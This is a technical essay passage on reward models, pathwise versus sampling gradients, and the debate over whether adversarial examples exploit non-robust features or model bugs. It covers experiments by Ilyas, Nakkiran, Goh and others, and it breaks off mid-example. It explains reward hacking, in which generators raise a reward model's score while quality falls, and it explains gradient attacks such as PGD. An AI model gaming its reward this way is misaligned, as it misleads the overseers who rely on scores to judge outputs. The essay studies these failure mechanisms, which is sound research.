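# Non-robust predictive features in reward models and their amplification by gradient-trained policies

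## Reward models, gradients and the question at issue

A reward model is a neural network that estimates, as a single number, how much people would like an output, such as a chatbot's reply or a picture made from a caption. Developers train it on records of human choices, then use it in place of human judges because having people judge every output of a training run is impractical. They use its scores to train a second network, the generator (or "policy"), to produce higher-scoring outputs. Developers train both chatbots and image generators this way. The training tends to improve outputs at first, but with further training the generator often produces outputs that score very well and that people like less than the earlier ones.

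One explanation of this failure, drawn from research on image classifiers, is that the reward model has learned patterns that predict human choices, even though people don't care if these patterns change. Training the generator then amplifies them. A rival explanation is that the failure comes from accidental errors in the particular reward model. To tell the two apart, we need to know how a reward model arrives at its scores and how a gradient taken through it changes a generator.

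### From human choices to a score

Reward models are trained on preference data, which consists of pairs of outputs and a record of which one a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. The question was who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second reply. The record includes the question, the replies and the choice, but not the reason for the choice. The preferred reply named a different man, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a single choice cannot show which of these differences influenced the person.

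Preference data for images also come from comparing pairs. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes two image reward models, Human Preference Score v2 and PickScore, which both started from the same image-and-text network, OpenCLIP-H. For Human Preference Score v2, annotators chose between two images made for the same prompt, while for PickScore, users of a web app rated pairs they had generated themselves.

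To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose $r(a) = 2$ and $r(b) = 0.5$. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that $a$ wins 82 times in 100. Equal scores would give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 would give 95. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and a choice has more effect when the model gave it a lower probability. If the person chose $a$, the pair pushes the two scores apart with a force of $1 - 0.82 = 0.18$. If the person chose $b$, it pushes them together with a force of 0.82.

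In this formula, the predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. The data also constrain the scores only for the kinds of output that people compared, though the network still returns a score for outputs unlike any of them.

A language reward model often computes its score as a weighted sum, $r = \eta^\top \phi$, where $\phi$ is a list of numbers that the network produces from the prompt and reply (4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). Liu and colleagues point out that if $\phi$ is held fixed, fitting the weights $\eta$ is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the lists for the two replies being compared. An entry gets weight if it helps predict which reply was preferred, whatever it represents. In practice developers train the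 whole network, so the entries of $\phi$ also shift towards whatever predicts well.

### Raising the score with a gradient

Write the generator as a function $x = g(\theta, \varepsilon)$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, $\varepsilon$ for random noise and $x$ for the output. In a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, $\varepsilon$ is a field of pure noise and $g$ is the whole series of steps that gradually removes the noise until a picture remains. (The prompt is a further input, which the notation can do without.) The aim is to raise the average of $r(g(\theta, \varepsilon))$ over the noise. When both networks are differentiable, the chain rule gives

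$$\nabla_\theta\, r\big(g(\theta,\varepsilon)\big) = J^\top\, \nabla_x r(x),$$

where $J$, the Jacobian of $g$, records how each part of the output responds to each parameter.

The computation starts with the right-hand factor, the reward model's gradient $\nabla_x r(x)$, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each pixel value rises. Multiplying by $J^\top$ converts this into a gradient for the generator's parameters. For example, suppose a generator has one parameter, and a unit increase in it adds 1 unit of brightness and 2 units of fine grain to the picture. If the reward gradient is 0.5 for brightness and 3 for grain, the parameter's gradient is $1 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 3 = 6.5$. The result is the same whether or not a person cares about grain. A gradient computed this way is called the pathwise gradient, known in other literatures as "infinitesimal perturbation analysis"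 or "stochastic backpropagation", according to *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015).

The sampling-based gradient does without $\nabla_x r$. If $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the generator produces $x$, then $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, and it follows that

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

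The sampling route draws some outputs, scores them, and shifts probability towards those that scored above a baseline, a constant that reduces the estimate's variance without biasing it. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of such methods, distinguishes this route, which differentiates a probability distribution, from the pathwise route, which differentiates the path from parameters to objective. The sampling route needs only one number per output, so a person or a software test could supply the reward as well as a network. The pathwise route uses the gradient $\nabla_x r$, which contains 786,432 numbers for a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. This extra information makes it fast, and Clark and colleagues used it to maximise an aesthetic score over 200 times faster than a sampling-based algorithm did. It also passes the fine detail of the reward model's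 surface directly into the generator, whether that detail is right or wrong.

### Where each gradient is in use

Developers use pathwise gradients of a human-preference reward mainly in diffusion image generators, with direct reward fine-tuning methods such as DRaFT and ReFL. The chain rule was used in the same way earlier in actor-critic control, where one network (the actor) chooses a robot's movements and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. The optimiser uses the critic's gradient with respect to the movement to update the actor. These critics learn from the rewards that the environment returns, so they are not reward models in the sense used here, but they show how the method depends on the quality of the gradient. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025) ran four optimisers on a two-dimensional test function.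 One used sampling, and the other three used pathwise gradients from the true function, an accurate learned copy and an inaccurate learned copy. All three pathwise runs, including the one with the inaccurate copy, moved with much less scatter than the sampling run. Low variance therefore does not show that the direction is right, and Voelcker and colleagues stress that the method needs either the objective's own gradients or a strong substitute.

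Most language models learn by sampling, because text consists of discrete tokens. A slight change in $\theta$ either leaves the chosen word the same or replaces it with another, so the choice has no useful derivative. *NeuroMAS* (2026), a paper on training several language models jointly, states that the reward "cannot be differentiated through the sampled tokens". *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) proves more generally that, for common discrete variables, no pathwise estimator is unbiased for every differentiable function. The Gumbel–Softmax trick replaces the discrete choice with a smooth blend of the options, and straight-through estimators keep the discrete choice but treat it as smooth when computing the gradient. Both introduce bias. Developers therefore usually train chatbots with a sampling-based algorithm such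 as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), typically with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

There are exceptions, and they may become more common. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, used a small language model that refines continuous vectors and converts them to words only at the last step. They trained a critic to predict, from the unfinished vectors, whether a checking program would accept the answer, and sent the critic's gradient back into the model. On Game24, an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 58.2% with the best variant of this pathwise method and to 47.4% with a sampling-based gradient. The reward came from a program, though, rather than from human preferences.

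### Reward hacking and adversarial examples

Reward hacking is a rise in the reward model's score without a matching rise in what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large model, then optimised against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. The same thing happened under best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-$n$ sampling changes no parameters and computes no gradient, so a theory of gradients alone cannot explain all reward hacking.

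An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network err. Given an input $x$ that a classifier labels correctly, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$, no larger than some small bound $\rho$, such that the classifier labels $x + \delta$ differently. The two inputs look the same to a person. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed that a single step along the sign of the gradient, too small to see, could change the label that a well-known image classifier gave to a picture. Another network misclassified 89.4% of the inputs altered by the same method, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

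The standard procedure for making such inputs is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps where the earlier method took one. It usually starts from a random point close to $x$. At each step it computes the gradient of the classifier's loss $L$ with respect to the input, moves the input a little way along it, and, if the total change has grown too large, pulls the input back to the nearest permitted point. *AuxBlocks* (2019), a paper on defences, writes the update in essentially this form:

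$$x_{N+1} = \Pi\big(x_N + \alpha\, \nabla_x L(x_N, y)\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ sets the step size and $\Pi$ is the pulling back. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) also used PGD for defence, by training a classifier on the worst inputs that the procedure could find.

To attack a reward model, one puts $r$ in the place of $L$. Each PGD step then changes the picture by $\alpha \nabla_x r(x)$, before any pulling back. A pathwise training step with step size $\eta$ changes the generator's parameters by $\eta J^\top \nabla_x r(x)$, and the picture that the generator makes from the same noise changes, to first order, by

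$$\eta\, J J^\top\, \nabla_x r(x).$$

PGD and training both follow the gradient $\nabla_x r(x)$. PGD applies it directly to one picture, while training first multiplies it by the matrix $JJ^\top$, which keeps the changes that the generator can easily make and damps the rest. If the generator's parameters were the pixel values themselves, $J$ would be the identity matrix and the two steps would differ only in PGD's projection.

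In real systems the differences are larger. A training step averages over many noise draws and prompts, so a trick that works on only one picture tends to cancel out, while one that works on most pictures accumulates. Training also has no bound $\rho$. Developers may use a penalty or early stopping to keep the generator near its starting point, but nothing keeps the change invisible. This is why a reward-hacked picture can look plainly wrong while an adversarial example looks untouched.

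Clark and colleagues illustrated the link using an ordinary classifier in place of the reward model. They fine-tuned an image generator so that the classifier would label its pictures for the prompt "mouse" as "cat". The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures. A handful of pictures and a classifier provide little evidence about human preferences, but they show that one training method can produce both kinds of result. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) goes further and describes reward hacking in image generators as a form of adversarial attack. Both processes follow a gradient, which supports the paper's account of the mechanism but leaves open what the gradient points to.

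### The explanation in four claims

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that attacks on classifiers exploit patterns that are highly predictive in the data yet brittle, and they supported this with experiments. Applying their idea to reward models requires a few definitions. A useful feature is a function of the input that correlates with the label on the data distribution (for preference data, the label is the person's choice). A non-robust feature is a useful feature whose correlation with the label can be removed or reversed by changes that do not matter to a human. Reply length is instead a visible shortcut, because people can see it and it may predict their choices, but it is not what they value. A bug is an error specific to one trained model that does not reflect any regularity in the data. *Adversarial Samples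 Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples are bugs in this sense.

With these terms the explanation comes to four claims.

1. Preference data contain non-robust features: properties that predict which output people choose, and that changes of no concern to people can alter.
2. Reward models trained on such data use these features, so that altering a feature alters the score.
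3. Gradient ascent on the reward moves these features more than it moves other properties of the output.
4. The movement of these features accounts for most reward hacking in generators trained this way, ahead of bugs.

Each claim depends on the one before it but doesn't follow from it. A faint regularity in image grain might predict choices, yet the reward model might still give it no weight. The reward model might depend on the regularity, but if the generator can't easily produce it, $JJ^\top$ would suppress the change. Or training might greatly amplify the grain, while the damage people object to comes from a visible shortcut, such as garish colour.

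Evidence from language models bears mainly on the first two claims, because the third concerns a gradient that most language models never receive. The fourth is about proportions, and inspecting spoiled outputs will not settle it, because a bug and a non-robust feature both raise the score along $\nabla_x r$ and can produce the same ugly image. Only the feature reflects a predictive pattern in the data, so a second reward model trained from scratch on new comparisons from the same source could learn it again, but there is no particular reason to expect that model to repeat the bug.

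## Useful but non-robust features in image classifiers

Every picture in an image-classification task has a known label, so an experimenter can check whether the brittle patterns a classifier has learned predict that label. Ilyas and colleagues formally defined such patterns in 2019 and built altered training sets to look for them. Their experiments bear on the first two claims of the explanation, but they use class labels in place of human preferences and include no generator. Applying the results to reward models is an analogy until someone tests it there.

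### The definitions

In a two-class task, let the label $y$ be $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a real number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks or a weighted sum of pixel values that nobody could describe in words. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution, because otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful.

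A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho.$$

The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign and negative when their signs differ, so the average measures how strongly the feature correlates with the label. Because of the rescaling, the average cannot exceed 1.

To define robustness, let $\Delta(x)$ be the set of changes that an adversary may make to the image $x$. A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if

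$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

For each image, the adversary picks the permitted change that most reduces the agreement between feature and label, and the resulting agreement is averaged over all images. A useful, non-robust feature has a $\rho$ clearly above zero but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. The worst permitted changes therefore push the average below zero, so that the feature points more strongly to the wrong class than to the right one.

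A feature that is a plain weighted sum of pixels shows how this can happen. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), one of several comments on the paper in the journal *Distill*, works out the case. Let $f(x) = a^\top x / s$, where the data have mean zero and $s$ is the standard deviation of $a^\top x$ across images. If the adversary may move an image by any distance up to $\varepsilon$, then

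$$\text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{s}.$$

When $a$ has length 1, $s$ is the standard deviation of natural images along the direction $a$. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and two directions each have a usefulness of 0.6. If $s$ is 5 for the first direction, the penalty is 0.1 and the robust usefulness is 0.5, and if $s$ is 0.25 for the second, the penalty is 2 and the robust usefulness is $-1.4$. A direction along which natural images hardly vary can therefore be predictive but very easy to overturn, because a step that is tiny compared with the whole image is large compared with the usual variation in that direction.

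Robustness depends on the choice of $\Delta$. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Ilyas and colleagues permitted any change of Euclidean length up to 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a photograph's 3,072 values, this is about 0.009 each, or a little over two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Permitting small rotations instead would give a different list of non-robust features. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), their replies to the *Distill* comments, the same team accept that changes of bounded size are a very small part of what a classifier should withstand. For reward models, the relevant set contains every change that does not matter to a human, which is far larger and much harder to write down.

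Ordinary training, like fitting a reward model, gives weight to any feature that predicts the label, so a non-robust feature with a usefulness of 0.6 counts as much as an equally useful robust one. Adversarial training uses the worst permitted version of each image, so relying on a feature that the adversary can reverse raises the loss.

### Filtering a training set

If classifiers become vulnerable by learning brittle features, a training set without those features should yield a sturdier classifier even under ordinary training. Nobody can delete features from a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier as a filter. They built the new "robustified" set one image at a time:

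1. Take a training image $x$ with label $y$ and record $g(x)$, the list of numbers in the filter's last layer before its decision.
2. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class, as a starting point.
3. Change the pixels of the starting image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring its list of numbers as close as possible to $g(x)$.
4. Store the result with the label $y$.

The starting image has no connection with $y$, so anything left over from it is uninformative, and only the features that the filter uses carry the label. As a control, the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary classifier as the filter. They then trained new classifiers on each set in the ordinary way and measured their accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test images, with and without adversarial attacks.

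| Training | Untouched | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Training on the robustified set gave a classifier some resistance, which ordinary training on the original photographs did not. The control set gave high accuracy but almost no resistance, which suggests that the resistance came from the choice of filter and not from the matching procedure alone. The control images tend to look like their starting images, so most of their labels seem wrong to a person, yet the classifier trained on them reached 87.68% accuracy.

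Later work found less resistance than these figures suggest. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment in 2026 but limited the change to each pixel value instead of the total length of the change. At a limit of 3/255, the classifier trained on robustified images kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255, the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used AutoAttack, a stronger procedure than plain PGD, and reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on robustified images to 12.37% at 4/255.

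The two papers explain the shortfall differently. Li and colleagues conclude that the data are only part of the cause, and that a network can be vulnerable even when it learns from robust features. The 2026 paper concludes that the filter had let non-robust features through. Its evidence is a second round of filtering that used the classifier trained on robustified images as the filter. The resulting images looked like their starting images, as they do with an ordinary classifier. On either account, altering the data alone changed how vulnerable a classifier became, but the robustified set did not cleanly separate robust features from non-robust ones.

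### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The other two constructions instead try to make only brittle features predictive of the label. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target class $t$, and used 100 steps of PGD to alter the image until an ordinary classifier assigned it to $t$. The alteration stayed within the bound of 0.5, so an image of a dog still looked like the same dog. They then labeled the altered image $t$.

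The random-target set used a random $t$ for each image. The fixed-target set always used the next class in the list as $t$, so every image of one class received the same wrong label. To a person, nearly all of the random-target set and all of the fixed-target set look mislabelled. The team trained new classifiers from scratch on these sets and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which sorts larger photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish.

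| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet has no such simple baseline because its classes are uneven, with dogs making up 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories it draws on. The new classifiers were trained only on pictures whose visible content did not match the label, except by chance in the random-target set. Yet they learned something that holds for ordinary photographs, which must have come from the alterations.

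The fixed-target set gives lower accuracy but better evidence that non-robust features are useful. Engstrom and colleagues explain why with a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and that the attack can shift by only 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, but the attack always shifts it towards the label, so pictures labelled "cat" average 0.1 and pictures labelled "dog" average $-0.1$. A new classifier could learn this faint signal and do well on real photographs without using any non-robust feature. With fixed targets, every dog is labelled "cat" and has a value of $-0.9$ after the attack, while every cat is labelled "dog" and has a value of 0.9. A classifier that relied on the feature would get real photographs wrong, so robust features like this one cannot explain the accuracy that the fixed-target set produces.

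Ilyas and colleagues also scored the classifier trained on the fixed-target set against shifted labels, which count the next class in the list as the right answer. A classifier that had learned from visible content would do well on these labels, but this one scored 16.2%, compared with 43.7% on the true labels. The result reversed when the team built the set with an adversarially trained classifier, which offers few brittle features to alter. The classifier trained on that set scored 65.5% on the shifted labels and 5.8% on the true ones.

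Other groups have obtained the main result, with different numbers. The 2026 replication reached 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the fixed-target experiment with a smaller network and larger alterations. When he limited the total length of the change, the new classifier scored 33.2% with the true labels and 27.3% with the shifted ones. When he limited the change to each pixel value, it scored 23.7% with the true labels and 40.4% with the shifted ones. All the scores with true labels are well above chance, so the finding that alterations carry predictive information seems secure. Whether a classifier relies more on the brittle features or on the visible ones depends on how the experimenter makes the alterations.

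The same idea could explain transfer, in which an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others trained separately. The classifiers may have learned the same brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues built a fixed-target set using ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and trained five kinds of network on it. The kinds that scored higher on real images after this training were also fooled more often by attacks on ResNet-50 when trained in the ordinary way. With only five kinds of network, the pattern could also arise because some resemble ResNet-50 more than others do. Nakkiran's results also fit the explanation, since classifiers he trained on attacks designed not to transfer did not learn the true classes.

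### Leakage and distillation

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much of the accuracy could come from robust features that the attack had slightly changed. He took ten weighted sums of pixels from a robust linear classifier, one for each class, and verified mathematically that they were robust to small changes. He then trained a linear classifier on these ten features alone. With the random-target set it reached 23.5% on real CIFAR-10 images, so some robust information had leaked into the labels. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that is the original paper's figure for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. The leak is therefore a larger share of the result than his comparison implies, and he notes that more complex features might reveal more of it. With the fixed-target set the same method gave 6.81%, which is below chance. Goh accepts that non-robust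 features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target accuracy, and Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed that set with leakage in mind.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, doubted that the alterations were needed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, so that it still made many mistakes, and had it label the 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it labelled wrongly, without altering their pixels. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. He also trained a network to classify handwritten digits and had it label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels classified real digits with 91.04% accuracy.

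Wallace explains the results of Ilyas and colleagues as distillation, in which one network learns what another has learned by training on its answers. On this reading, a classifier's errors contain a great deal of information about the classifier, and a second network can recover it. Engstrom and colleagues reply that their results also hold when the second network has a different architecture, so it cannot be copying the first one's weights. They conclude that it must be learning features, as their theory says. An imperfect classifier might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A network that learns from this error will also associate green with frogs, and it will do fairly well on real photographs because the association is partly true.

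The reply is convincing for the fixed-target set. A fixed rule chooses the labels there, so the first classifier can pass on information only through the pixel changes it causes, and these must contain what the second network learns. Wallace also gives a two-dimensional example in which a network memorises random labels for 32 points, and a second network trained on adversarial examples of the first recovers 23 of them. Distillation can therefore pass on memorised random labels as well as real regularities. However, such memorisation would not help on test images that neither network has seen, and Ilyas and colleagues measured accuracy on such images. Their classifiers also reached 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones on CIFAR-10.1, a second test set that other researchers collected later.

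### What the definition lets in

The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature admits some features that the experiments exclude. Goh shows this by combining two weighted sums of pixels, one useful and robust, the other non-robust and unrelated to the label. The mixture meets the definition because the first part makes it useful and the second makes it non-robust, even though no non-robust pattern in the data predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues concede the point in their paper. They answer that the fixed-target experiment excludes such mixtures. An attack on a mixture would flip only its useless part and leave the robust part pointing to the original class. A new classifier trained on the attacked images would then link the robust part to the wrong label and fail on real images, but theirs succeeded. Goh agrees that the experiment can distinguish the two cases, and he describes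 finding a definition that does so as an open problem.

Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous. He points out that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust one with the same value on every image in the data distribution. This second feature copies the first on images that occur and reverses its value on the altered images next to them. It is exactly as useful as the original, since usefulness depends only on images that occur, but it fails under attack because attacks use images outside that set. Every data distribution therefore has useful, non-robust features in the formal sense, so we learn nothing about the data from their existence.

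Engstrom and colleagues answer other parts of Nakkiran's comment but not this charge. The reply to Goh suggests the best available answer, which is to rely on experiments rather than the definition. Countless possible functions are artificial copies of the kind Nakkiran describes, but nothing in training would lead a new network to learn one of them. If a network trained from scratch on altered images then classifies unaltered ones correctly, the alterations contained a pattern that ordinary training can find and that holds in the data. This test depends on the kind of network and the training method, as Nakkiran says the definition does, but it isn't vacuous, because it can fail. Researchers need an equivalent test for reward models, because under the formula alone any preference dataset would count as full of non-robust features.

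### Usefulness outside supervised classification

Li and colleagues accept that the brittle patterns help a classifier but deny that they are real features. They argue that a real feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. To test this, they used the filtering procedure to make a robust and a non-robust version of CIFAR-10, then trained networks on each version by ordinary classification and by three methods that do not use labels. Of these three, contrastive learning matches different crops and recolourings of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in missing patches, and diffusion models remove added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's learned representation.

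Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same method achieves with natural images, and used the lowest of the four ratios as the score. The robust version scored 0.791 and the non-robust version 0.307. Attacks transferred well between three different architectures trained by ordinary classification, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

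Their results narrow the scope of the 2019 paper more than they contradict it. The original definition requires only correlation with the label, which the brittle patterns have. In the non-robust version of CIFAR-10, each picture looks like its starting image, and only a faint overlay connects it with its label. Training without labels does little to make a network preserve this overlay, so the network's low score does not show that the overlay is uninformative. Li and colleagues also ran this test only on the filtered sets, not on the random-target or fixed-target sets, which supply the main evidence. Their finding still matters for reward models, which learn from labelled comparisons but usually start from a network that was trained in some other way and need not contain the brittle features found in ordinary classifiers.

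### Explanations based on superposition

Recent work looks for the cause inside the network. A layer of a network holds a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each concept that the network represents as a direction in the space of such lists. If there are more concepts than numbers in the list, the directions cannot all be at right angles. This crowding is called superposition. It causes interference, because activating one concept slightly activates every other concept whose direction overlaps with its own. If $a_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1, the network reads concept $j$ as

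$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

On natural images most of the $a_i$ are zero, so the sum stays small. An attacker can make it large by changing many of the $a_i$ slightly. For example, if 100 other concepts each overlap with concept $j$ by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 shifts the reading of $j$ by 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers. By changing how often the features occurred, they could increase this crowding, called superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they could only estimate it indirectly, from how accurately a second network could reconstruct a layer's activity as a sum of a few features. The reconstruction was more accurate for adversarially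 trained versions, which suggests less superposition. Images altered by PGD also activated about 351 features in the last stage, compared with 126 for unaltered images. They could not change superposition directly in ResNet-18, and they acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the classifier's vulnerability it causes.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial task for which the best attack can be calculated. Each input number is evidence for one class, the right answer is the class with the most total evidence, and the network must pass all the evidence through a layer with fewer numbers than there are classes. The best attack changes each input in proportion to the overlap between its class's direction in that layer and the difference between the directions of the two classes that the attacker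 wants to confuse. It therefore changes the evidence for other classes too. Attacks found by PGD closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored 0. As the arrangement of features became more alike across networks, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%. Image classifiers with a similar narrow layer also showed the predicted structure. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a sufficient but not necessary condition for vulnerability, and as an addition to the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

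In the artificial task, networks trained on similar data pack their features together (superposition) in similar ways and so share weaknesses, even though the attack works partly through evidence irrelevant to the two classes concerned. An attack can therefore transfer without relying only on brittle patterns that predict the label, which weakens one inference invited by the 2019 account. The shared weakness is neither a non-robust feature nor a bug peculiar to one model. Transfer alone does not explain why a new network trained on altered images can classify unaltered images correctly. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could explain this too, with the alterations encoding interfering combinations of useful features, but their experiments do not test this.

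## Bugs, and how they are told apart from features

A trained network contains accidental errors as well as brittle patterns from its data, and an attack can exploit either. The remedy depends on which it exploits. If every adversarial example came from accidental errors, robustness might only require better models, such as ones that overfit less, which Engstrom and colleagues say would be good news. But training encourages a better model as much as a worse one to learn brittle patterns that predict the label.

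### What counts as a bug

A small change to an input can make a trained model err. The error is a bug if the change neither adds nor removes a pattern that predicts the label in the data, so that only that model's particular weights explain the error. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* defines bugs in much the same way and calls them blind spots of one set of weights.

Engstrom and colleagues describe a simple classifier that gives a large weight to a quantity carrying no information about ordinary photographs. Suppose the quantity stays near zero on those photographs and its weight is 100. It hardly affects ordinary predictions, but an attacker who raises it by 0.05 adds 5 to the score for "cat". A second classifier trained from another random start is unlikely to give that quantity a large weight, so the change shouldn't fool it. A new network trained on images altered in this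 way would learn to use the quantity and do badly on ordinary photographs.

### An attack that avoids features

PGD can use features and bugs together, so its success doesn't show that bugs exist. Nakkiran gives the example of altering a picture of a dog until a classifier calls it a plane. PGD may make the picture bluer, and blueness does predict planes because they usually appear against blue sky.

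To keep such features out, Nakkiran trained ten more classifiers from different random starts. He then looked for changes that made the attacked classifier $f$ choose a target class $t$ while the other ten, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, kept the true label $y$. Each step of his attack is

$$x_{N+1} = \Pi\Big(x_N - \alpha\Big[\nabla_x L(f, x_N, t) + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \nabla_x L(f_i, x_N, y)\Big]\Big).$$

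The first gradient pushes $f$ towards "plane", and the second keeps the other ten at "dog". Adding blue would push all eleven towards "plane", so the two gradients tend to cancel in that direction. In a direction that only $f$ responds to, the second gradient is close to zero, so the step follows the first.

Nakkiran tested for transfer on a freshly trained classifier outside the group of ten, and counted a success only if it chose the same target class. He also repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which a new network trains on altered images that all carry the label of the next class. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

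| Attack | Fools $f$ | Transfers | New network, true labels | New network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, each pixel value limited | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, each pixel value limited | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, total length limited | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, total length limited | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack fooled $f$ almost as often as PGD did, but a new network trained on the altered images did not learn the real task. It scored 2.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing, because it learned from the visible content, which in this set is always labeled as the next class.

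The replication in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* used random targets, which make the visible content almost useless for predicting the labels. Networks trained on images from ordinary PGD reached 62.0% accuracy on real photographs, while those trained on images from Nakkiran's attack reached 11.3%, about the level of guessing. This answers the possible objection that the visible content had simply outweighed the alterations.

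The method's second gradient favours any change that raises the other ten classifiers' confidence in "dog", so the altered picture may contain extra dog features as well as a bug. The failed retraining shows that the picture lacks usable plane features, but the attack may still have changed other features. Nakkiran concludes that standard PGD finds features and that bugs are also abundant. His attack nearly always found a bug when he steered it towards one, but this doesn't show how often an ordinary attack uses bugs.

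### Fragility without a fragile feature

Nakkiran's other construction is a dataset with no brittle pattern to learn. Every image is a black or white square, with pixel values of $-1$ or $+1$ plus random noise of up to 0.1. The label gives the colour, but 10% of labels are wrong. Every pixel is at least 0.9 from zero, so a classifier that adds up the pixels will identify the colour even if an attacker shifts each pixel by almost 0.9.

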